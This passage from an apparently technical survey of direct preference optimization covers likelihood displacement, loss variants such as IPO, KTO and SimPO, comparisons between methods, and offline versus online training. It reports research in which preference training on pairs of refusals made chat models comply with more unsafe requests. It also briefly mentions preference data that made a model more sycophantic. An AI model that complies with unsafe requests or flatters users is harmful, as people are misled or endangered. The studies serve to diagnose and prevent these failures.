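| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

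Displacement is harmless when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". But when the two words in the pair had similar meanings, much of the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning. Displacement doesn't require long responses, large datasets or an SFT stage, which earlier researchers had blamed for it. This experiment used one prompt and one-word answers, and displacement also occurred in models that had skipped SFT.

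Razin and colleagues explain the effect through the last layer of the model, which has a vector for each word. The dot product of that vector and the model's internal state is the word's raw score, or logit. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for a plain tone, and that "No" is (−1, 0.5), "Never" is (−1, −1) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1.5). The agreement components cancel, and "Yes" has a larger dot product with this difference than "No" does. A move along it that adds 3 to the logit of "No" therefore adds 6 to that of "Yes" and subtracts 6 from that of "Never". If "No" started at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, "No" falls to 30%, "Yes" rises to 70% and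 "Never" drops to almost nothing, so the policy's most likely answer is now "Yes", even though it was trained to prefer "No" to "Never".

For longer responses, the similarity of the model's internal states also matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

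$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_c, S_r\rangle-\|S_c\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The theory behind the score describes only the immediate effect of a small update and treats the internal states as freely adjustable, so the researchers tested the score empirically. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more of it as the scores rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of the two responses' final internal states predicted the effect.

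### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They sampled two responses from each of two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, to every unsafe request in SORRY-Bench. Both models already refused most of these requests. The researchers preferred refusals, as identified by a judge model, to all other responses, and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

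The data rewarded only refusing, so the drop in refusals can't be the trade-off for helpfulness that developers often accept. The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training a model to prefer one polite refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and some of the probability that the refusals lost went to answers that complied. The models had written these responses themselves, so on-policy data doesn't prevent the problem.

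Razin and colleagues propose dropping the pairs whose responses are too similar. They normalised the CHES score by response length, because it tends to be high when the rejected response is longer, and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, also prevented refusal rates from falling but raised them less.

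The filter needs only one pass of the model over the data, but it discards most of the pairs. It still worked when it kept up to 15% of them, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. The pairs it kept mostly had one refusal and one compliant answer, and a developer who already has refusal labels could select those directly. Razin and colleagues didn't establish whether the filter helps with general chat data.

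The result also complicates the earlier advice that paired responses should differ only in quality, because they need to differ clearly in the behaviour the pair is meant to teach.

### Penalties that cover only the responses in the data

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the KL penalty. They write the penalty in a more general form, with $t$ for a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model:

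$$D_f=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t),\qquad t=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37, gives the KL divergence. Lowering a response's probability to 37% of its reference value therefore reduces that response's term in the sum. This does no harm when the sum covers all responses, because the probability taken from one response goes to others and raises their terms.

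However, Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss would not change if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. A policy optimal under that weaker penalty gives every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most 37% of its reference probability. The 37% limit assumes that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is nearly always true when the dataset has two responses per prompt.

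To avoid this, $f$ should have its minimum at $t=1$ or above. It must also become infinitely steep as $t$ approaches zero, or the derivation of a DPO-style loss fails. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex (bowl-shaped), but the new proof shows this is unnecessary. Pipano and colleagues chose the nonconvex function $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at $t=1$, and called the resulting method SquaredPO. Its loss is the DPO loss with beta divided by $t$ for each response, so beta doubles for a response whose probability has halved.

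The change also makes the loss approach zero sooner. Suppose beta starts at 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 4. The DPO loss is still 0.513, while the SquaredPO loss is almost zero and so does little more to push down the chosen response's probability.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared its summaries with those of the model before training:

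| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses also lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. The condition on $f$ is necessary for preventing displacement, but nobody has proved that it is sufficient.

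The win rates are limited evidence for SquaredPO. It avoided DPO's decline, but its summaries were barely better than those of the model before preference training. DPO was slightly ahead after one pass through the data, which is where most developers stop. The comparison also used a beta of 0.01, which lets DPO move the model far from its starting point. All the runs used LoRA, which needs less memory and compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

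### Separate weights for the chosen and rejected responses

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out when the chosen response will fall. Let $s_c$ and $s_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $d_c$ and $d_r$ the weights that the loss gives them. For small updates, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate

$$d_c\,\|s_c\|^2-d_r\,\langle s_c,s_r\rangle$$

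The first term raises the probability of the chosen response. The second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response, which usually lowers the chosen response's probability too because the two gradients tend to point in similar directions. DPO always gives both terms the same weight.

Suppose the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability has length 1, the gradient for the rejected response has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.7. If the update gives both gradients a weight of 1, the chosen log-probability changes at a rate of $1-0.7\times 2=-0.4$ and the rejected one at $0.7\times 2-4=-2.6$. Both fall, and the gap between them grows. The chosen log-probability holds steady or rises while the rejected one falls only if the chosen weight is between 1.4 and 2.86 times the rejected weight. As the cosine similarity approaches 1, this range shrinks to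 a single point, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that similar responses cause the most displacement.

The proposed remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the two weights during training so that their ratio stays near the middle of the range, which is 2 here. It works with DPO and many of its variants. It adds little training time because it estimates gradient lengths from the output layer alone. A run on Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

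Calibration raised the average benchmark score of Mistral 7B trained with DPO from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated run had clearly failed, since the model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, which is no better than guessing. Several other direct methods reached about 36 without calibration, and calibration changed their averages by less than half a point. On Qwen 2.5 7B, where the uncalibrated DPO run succeeded, the gain was 0.5 points. Calibration therefore seems to prevent failed runs more than it improves successful ones.

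### Ambiguous pairs without gradients

Filtering discards pairs that may still contain useful information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, propose a way to use them, called ComPO. They set aside the pairs whose two responses have nearly equal log-probabilities under the reference model (a difference of 3 or less) and run DPO on the rest. Each ComPO update on the remaining pairs then has four steps:

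1. The program makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, one at a time.
2. For each change, it checks whether the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A change passes only if both happened.
3. It combines the results into one direction, towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed.
4. It moves the weights in that direction, but skips the update if 20% or fewer of the changes passed.

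The method is called "zeroth-order" because it never computes a gradient. The check in step 2 requires the probability of the chosen response itself to rise, which the DPO loss doesn't. In one trial on Llama 3 8B Instruct with an ambiguous pair, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. The chosen response became only about 3% more likely.

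With only 100 ambiguous pairs, ComPO raised the same model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 35.8%, compared with 32.6% for ordinary DPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the AlpacaEval score rose from 24.1% to 26.2%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The new model's responses were shorter, and the researchers suggest that Arena-Hard favours longer ones.

It isn't clear that these gains come from avoiding displacement. In a further test on Mistral, ComPO helped about as much after DPO on all the pairs (27.0%) as after DPO on only the clear ones (27.1%). Removing the ambiguous pairs without adding ComPO made little difference. Equal log-probabilities are a weak sign of similarity, since two completely different responses can be equally likely. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that the CHES score might separate pairs better. Their convergence proof covers an idealised version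 of the method rather than the one they ran, which used 30 GPUs.

### Corrections for safety training

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, designed a loss for safety data by choosing the gradient they wanted and working backwards. Their method, Suan, makes two changes to DPO. It weights each pair by the policy's actual probabilities instead of by changes since the start of training, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have little influence. It also adds a penalty that pulls both responses back towards their reference probabilities:

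$$\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

This penalty separates cases that DPO treats alike. In the worked example above, it is about 1.3 when the log-probabilities change by +2 and −3, and 10.1 when they change by −5 and −18. A separate coefficient sets the penalty's weight.

The researchers trained eight base models, first on general instructions and then on safety preferences. DPO and a variant called SafeDPO made the models much safer, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. Suan came close to DPO's level of safety without these drawbacks. The researchers tracked the probability of the chosen responses only for Gemma 2, where it fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan.

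The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods. They didn't compare Suan with simpler remedies, such as an added SFT term or a similarity filter, and they left tests against adversarial prompts to future work.

DPO made models refuse too much in this study and too little in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The difference probably comes from the data. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals, whereas a dataset that contrasts safe with unsafe answers pushes the model towards refusal in general. A developer therefore can't predict which way behaviour will shift just from a fall in the probability of the preferred answers.

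### When a falling probability is harmless

The probability of one exact response matters little for long answers, because users will almost certainly never see that response word for word, even before its probability falls. A fall of 5 in log-probability makes a response about 150 times less likely, but over 200 tokens this averages about 2.5% per token. It matters more whether the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when they are, and suggest that it often is in general chat training, since DPO has improved many models.

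Sometimes the chosen response should become less likely. In delta learning, the chosen responses may be no better than the student's own, so a student that improves will move away from them. Geng and colleagues' model wrote far more headings than its chosen responses contained, so it is very unlikely to have kept giving those responses high probability. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe preserving the chosen response as a sensible goal after SFT, but "not universally optimal".

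Displacement is most dangerous when answers divide into a few categories with opposite consequences, such as refusing or complying, and both responses in a pair belong to the same category. Developers can track the chosen response's log-probability during training with little extra computation, but a drop is only a reason to look more closely. The next step is to sample responses from the trained model and measure the behaviour the pairs were meant to teach, such as the refusal rate on unsafe and harmless requests.

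## Variants of direct preference optimization and whether they differ

DPO has dozens of variants, and most of the papers that introduced them report an improvement over DPO. Five that come up often are IPO, conservative DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Each addresses a particular weakness of DPO, but later comparisons under the same conditions have found much smaller differences than the original papers reported.

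### Near-certain and noisy labels: IPO and conservative DPO

The margin $m=\Delta_c-\Delta_r$ measures how far training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers the first response in a pair, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m)=p$. With 80% agreement and $\beta=0.1$, the margin there is 13.9. When labels are unanimous, as they are for any pair with only one label, the loss has no minimum, so DPO can keep widening the margin, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

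Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives the margin a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1, the target margin is $1/0.2=5$. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's should therefore be $e^5\approx148$ times what it was under the reference model. Above 5 the loss rises again, so training reduces the margin.

IPO's target margin follows from a different choice of reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes this reward as the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses and everyone prefers the first. The first always beats the second and ties with itself, so its reward is $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.75$, and the second's is 0.25. Under the shared objective, the best policy's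 margin is the difference in reward divided by beta, which is $0.5/0.1=5$ when beta is 0.1. The KL penalty keeps its effect because this reward can't exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry score has to be infinite to explain unanimous labels.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) keeps the logistic loss but assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

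The weight on each pair becomes $\sigma(-\beta m)-\varepsilon$ instead of $\sigma(-\beta m)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a beta of 0.1, it starts at 0.4, reaches zero at a margin of 22 and then turns negative. The margins that minimise the three losses at that beta are:

| Labellers who prefer the first response | DPO | cDPO ($\varepsilon=0.1$) | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
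| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 22.0 | 5.0 |

These figures are for a model that can fit each pair separately and trains until it does. A single pass at a low learning rate may stop well short of any of them, in which case the choice of loss matters less.

The same value of beta can also mean different things in different papers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the IPO loss as $(\beta m-1)^2$, which makes the target for the margin $m$ 10 when beta is 0.1, twice the usual target.

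### Single good or bad labels: KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on labels for single responses, such as a thumbs up or down. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With $\Delta$ calculated for each response as $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are in DPO, the loss is

$$\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta-z)\big)\ \text{for a good response},\qquad \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(z-\beta\Delta)\big)\ \text{for a bad one}$$

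The reference point $z$ is beta times an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. Training pushes the implicit rewards of good responses above $z$ and those of bad responses below it. The coefficients $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the good and bad responses, respectively. With 9,000 good labels and 1,000 bad ones, for example, setting $\lambda_U$ to nine times $\lambda_D$ gives both classes the same total weight.

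KTO also weights errors differently from DPO. DPO's weight on a pair approaches 1 as the policy more strongly favours the rejected response. KTO's weight on a response peaks at 0.25, where $\beta\Delta=z$, and shrinks as $\beta\Delta$ moves away from $z$ in either direction. A response labelled bad whose implicit reward is 4 above the reference point has a weight of only 0.018. This protects the policy if the label is wrong, but the policy hardly learns from the response if it really is bad.

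### Training without a reference model: ORPO and SimPO

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage, starting from a pretrained model. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\bar p(y_c)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\bar p(y_c)}{1-\bar p(y_c)}-\log\frac{\bar p(y_r)}{1-\bar p(y_r)}\Big)$$

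The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second compares the odds of the two responses. If $\bar p$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, the sigmoid is 0.6, and the second term adds $0.51\lambda$ to the loss.

Combining SFT and preference training in a single stage seems to lose more in quality than it saves in training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with one stage and with two. One-stage ORPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then only ORPO's preference term gave 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

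Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) addresses a mismatch between training and use. DPO scores a response relative to the reference model, but the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that for almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token. SimPO uses that average as the reward:

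$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Dividing $\gamma$ by $\beta$ gives the corresponding gap in average log-probability per token. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the gap is 0.5, which makes a typical token of the chosen response about 1.65 times as probable as one of the rejected response.

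Dividing by length was the more important of the two changes. On a Mistral 7B model, SimPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 21.5%. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered it to 16.8%, while removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive text. SimPO has no KL penalty, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but warn that one is possible in principle.

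### Attempts to put the variants into one scheme

Raheja and Pochhi classify methods by their preference model, which links scores to choices, by their regularisation, which keeps the policy from moving too far, and by whether their data is fixed or freshly sampled. DPO and PPO-based RLHF both use the Bradley-Terry preference model but differ in the other two respects. SimPO keeps DPO's preference model and fixed data but replaces the implicit KL penalty with a target margin.

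The axes are useful for describing a new method, but the survey's stronger claim that all of these methods are special cases of one objective doesn't hold as stated. The survey derives DPO, IPO and the older SLiC-HF from an objective that depends on the margin between paired responses, measured relative to a reference model. That objective doesn't cover SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference model, or KTO, which doesn't use pairs.

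Gaikwad (2026), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, tests whether losses are equivalent using a procedure called Opal, which breaks a loss into three kinds of operation on the margin: adding a score for each response, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic loss. A loss reduces to a standard form if its weights depend only on the prompt, its margins come from a consistent set of scores, and its functions preserve order. Two losses with the same standard form count as equivalent.

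Of 33 methods, 25 reduced to 14 forms. Ten of the methods, including DPO and cDPO, share one form, and SimPO and ORPO share another. KTO doesn't reduce to any of these forms, because the weight on a response depends on where that response lies relative to the reference point.

Two losses are equivalent here if they favour the same response in every pair, even if they have different gradients and produce different models. DPO and cDPO therefore count as equivalent, although for unanimous labels DPO has no limit on the margin and cDPO stops at 22. Gaikwad lists IPO as meeting the condition about preserving order, but this classification is doubtful because IPO's squared loss breaks the condition by falling up to the target margin and rising after it.

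### Li's controlled comparison

Algebra can't show how well the trained models perform. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes in about 240 runs, using the same code, data source and optimiser for each method. The preference pairs consisted of the models' own responses to training problems from GSM8K, and the main measure was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems:

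| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO (best of three versions) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO was the worst of the preference methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. The 7B runs used LoRA, while the smaller runs updated all the weights. To check whether this explained the reversal, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA. SimPO scored 6.9% with both methods, so Li attributes the reversal to model size.

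A second experiment compared 20 losses, including DPO, at 1.5B parameters, with five random seeds each. With 19 comparisons against DPO, a few differences could look significant by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO came closest to a significant improvement, at 53.9% (p = 0.013), and cDPO scored 50.7%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring lower at 38.2%.

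In a comparison of SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and GRPO at 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 on the competition problems in MATH and 0.47 on average across three general benchmarks. Li concludes that changing the loss shifts scores by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for changing model size, and advises practitioners to use plain DPO in most cases.

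Li also found a bug that may affect other studies. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data, uses a seed of 0 unless the program supplies another. Li's program didn't, so runs that were meant to differ used the data in the same order and produced identical results. DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% with all three seeds. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B. Their ranking stayed the same, but DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. Two DPO runs at 3B that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

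### How far Li's conclusions hold

The study measures mathematical accuracy, not human preference. Labels based on correct answers have little of the noise that IPO and cDPO are designed to handle, and a dataset of pairs cannot test KTO's main advantage, which is learning from unpaired examples. The much smaller differences between methods on other tests are limited evidence that the losses are equivalent, because training on GSM8K had almost no effect on the general benchmarks. Every method's average there stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained 1.5B model's.

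The lack of a significant improvement also doesn't show that there was no improvement, because scores varied so much between seeds that a variant would have needed to beat DPO by roughly six points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's gain of 4.1 points is larger than many that researchers publish and would have passed an uncorrected test, but the experiment can't distinguish a real gain of that size from luck. It also gives little support to the estimate of 1 point. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss under all five seeds, which suggests that the bug was still present in part of this experiment.

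The shared settings probably explain much of SimPO's poor results. Li writes that each variant used its published defaults, but the listed settings give SimPO a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Li's values set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability per token, which would make a typical chosen token 148 times as probable as a rejected one. The recommended values set a target gap of 0.2 to 0.75.

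The other problem is that the main scores count only answers in a required format. Under looser marking, the untrained 3B model scored 62.9% instead of 10.7%, and training lowered its score to 44.3% after SFT and 42.9% after DPO. Li attributes a 68-point rise in DPO's accuracy between 3B and 7B to model size, but under looser marking the rise is about 42 points.

SimPO's lead at 7B also disappears under looser marking. DPO scored 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5% and SimPO 81.0%, so SimPO came last among the preference methods, as it did at the smaller sizes. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed bug, so SimPO's two-point lead under strict marking comes from a single ordering of the data. That lead is therefore weak evidence that the best loss depends on model size.

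### Evidence that the loss can matter

SimPO's original results point the other way. Meng and colleagues tuned the settings of every method and compared them on four starting models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
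| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO won all eight comparisons. IPO, KTO and ORPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval with every starting model, and Meng and colleagues remark that many variants have no advantage over DPO. SimPO's inventors ran the comparison, which is a reason to be cautious about the results.

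Gorbatovski and colleagues made the most thorough tuned comparison, which took about 651 GPU-days. They tested eight losses, in most cases trying at least six values of beta and several learning rates for each. The best beta ranged from 0.00001 for one method to 20 for SimPO, so using a single beta for every method would have been unfair to some of them. For DPO, the best beta was 0.003 for a Llama 8B chat model but 0.1 for a Qwen 7B maths model.

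Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise. They push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, even when the order is already right. ORPO here means its preference term alone, applied after SFT:

| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 14B, average of six maths tests |
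|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0 | 83.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 19.1 | 82.4 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 78.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | 83.0 | 32.8 |
| Four pointwise losses (range) | 13.5–17.3 | 79.1–82.7 | 30.8–31.0 |

On Arena-Hard, the margins of error are about two points either way, so the pairwise losses are hard to tell apart. The pointwise losses did worse on Arena-Hard and on the maths tests with a 14B model, although the two groups were about equal for a 3B model and on easy summarisation. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down together. They support this with experiments on very small networks, so the explanation is tentative. They didn't test KTO, which also scores responses one at a time.

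SimPO's results show that some differences remain after tuning. SimPO trailed DPO by four points on GSM8K, on a Qwen model of the same size as the one for which Li ranked SimPO first. On a Mistral 7B chat model, SimPO beat IPO by 22.3% to 15.9% on Arena-Hard, but IPO had the better length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval. SimPO may well suit open-ended chat better than mathematics, but developers who each looked at only one of these benchmarks could disagree about which loss is best.

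Larger gains may require changing more than the function of the margin. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family including DPO and IPO can improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is weak without making it worse on some prompts where the reference model is already ideal. This is because the margin starts at zero on every prompt, and moving it away from zero almost always reduces the loss, whether or not the policy needs to change. They also report higher win rates for a loss outside the family. The theorem describes the policy that fully minimises the loss, so a short training run may do less harm than the theorem implies.

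Another option is to tell the loss how much better the chosen response is, which ordinary preference labels leave out. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two responses' ratings, which datasets such as UltraFeedback already contain. Its method, Rating DPO, subtracts a multiple of this gap from $\beta m$ inside the sigmoid, so a clearly better response needs a larger margin than a slightly better one. The extra information helped Rating DPO beat DPO, IPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

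### When to leave plain DPO

Plain DPO is the sensible default for a developer who has preference pairs and an SFT model. Tuning its beta and learning rate should come before trying another loss, since the best beta for a chat model can be far below the common setting of 0.1.

The clearest reason to switch from DPO to a variant is the form of the data. KTO can use responses labelled individually as good or bad, which DPO can't, and Rating DPO is worth trying when the dataset includes reliable ratings. For chat models, SimPO has the best evidence of the variants, but the developer needs to tune $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together and check the result on more than one benchmark. SimPO's memory savings are a weaker reason to switch, because DPO can also avoid keeping the reference model in memory during training by using stored log-probabilities.

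*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO when labels are noisy, when training makes several passes over the data, or when the training loss approaches zero while results on held-out data get worse. This advice fits the mathematics, and cDPO should help for similar reasons, but none of these comparisons tested this by adding label noise. Stopping DPO earlier is easier to try first.

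A new loss is unlikely to correct for bad preference pairs. Olmo 3's preference data, for instance, made the model more sycophantic under every direct method that Blank and colleagues tried.

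## Fixed datasets compared with freshly sampled responses

Offline training uses only responses that some model generated before training began, while online training uses new responses sampled from the policy as it changes. Switching from offline to online training has improved results more than most changes to the loss function, although researchers disagree about why.

### Responses that the dataset lacks

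Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible responses. The reference model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never writes $y_3$. The dataset contains one pair, in which the labeller preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reference probabilities cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\Big)=\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

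The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $y_2$ has no probability and $y_1$ has some. A policy that writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has judged $y_3$. RLHF can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, and beta is 1:

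| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 88.2% | 9.8% | 2% | 0.105 | 0.36 |
| Policy B | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.105 | 3.23 |

Policies A and B have the same DPO loss because both make $y_1$ nine times as likely as $y_2$. RLHF would penalise B far more, since it estimates the KL divergence using responses sampled from the policy itself, and nine in ten of B's responses are $y_3$. RLHF would converge to B only if the reward model scored $y_3$ about 5.5 points above $y_1$.

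The original example comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024). *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by RLHF. The second part depends on a response having zero reference probability, as in the example. When every response has some reference probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the labels equally well. In practice, the methods differ in which solution training finds. A reward model scores $y_3$ based on what it learned from other responses, and RLHF uses that score whenever the policy generates $y_3$, while offline DPO gets no feedback on $y_3$.

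Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response not covered by the data, from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

Poor coverage gets worse during training. As the policy changes, it generates fewer responses like those in the dataset, so the labels provide less information about its current mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

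### Online and iterative DPO, step by step

The DPO loss works with labelled pairs from any source, so a developer can let the policy write them:

1. **Choose a scorer.** The developer trains a reward model on existing preference pairs or uses a ready-made one. For maths, a program that checks answers can do the job.
2. **Sample.** The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
3. **Score.** The scorer rates every response.
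4. **Pair.** The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the scorer only marks answers right or wrong, the program picks one of each and skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong.
5. **Update.** The program trains the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
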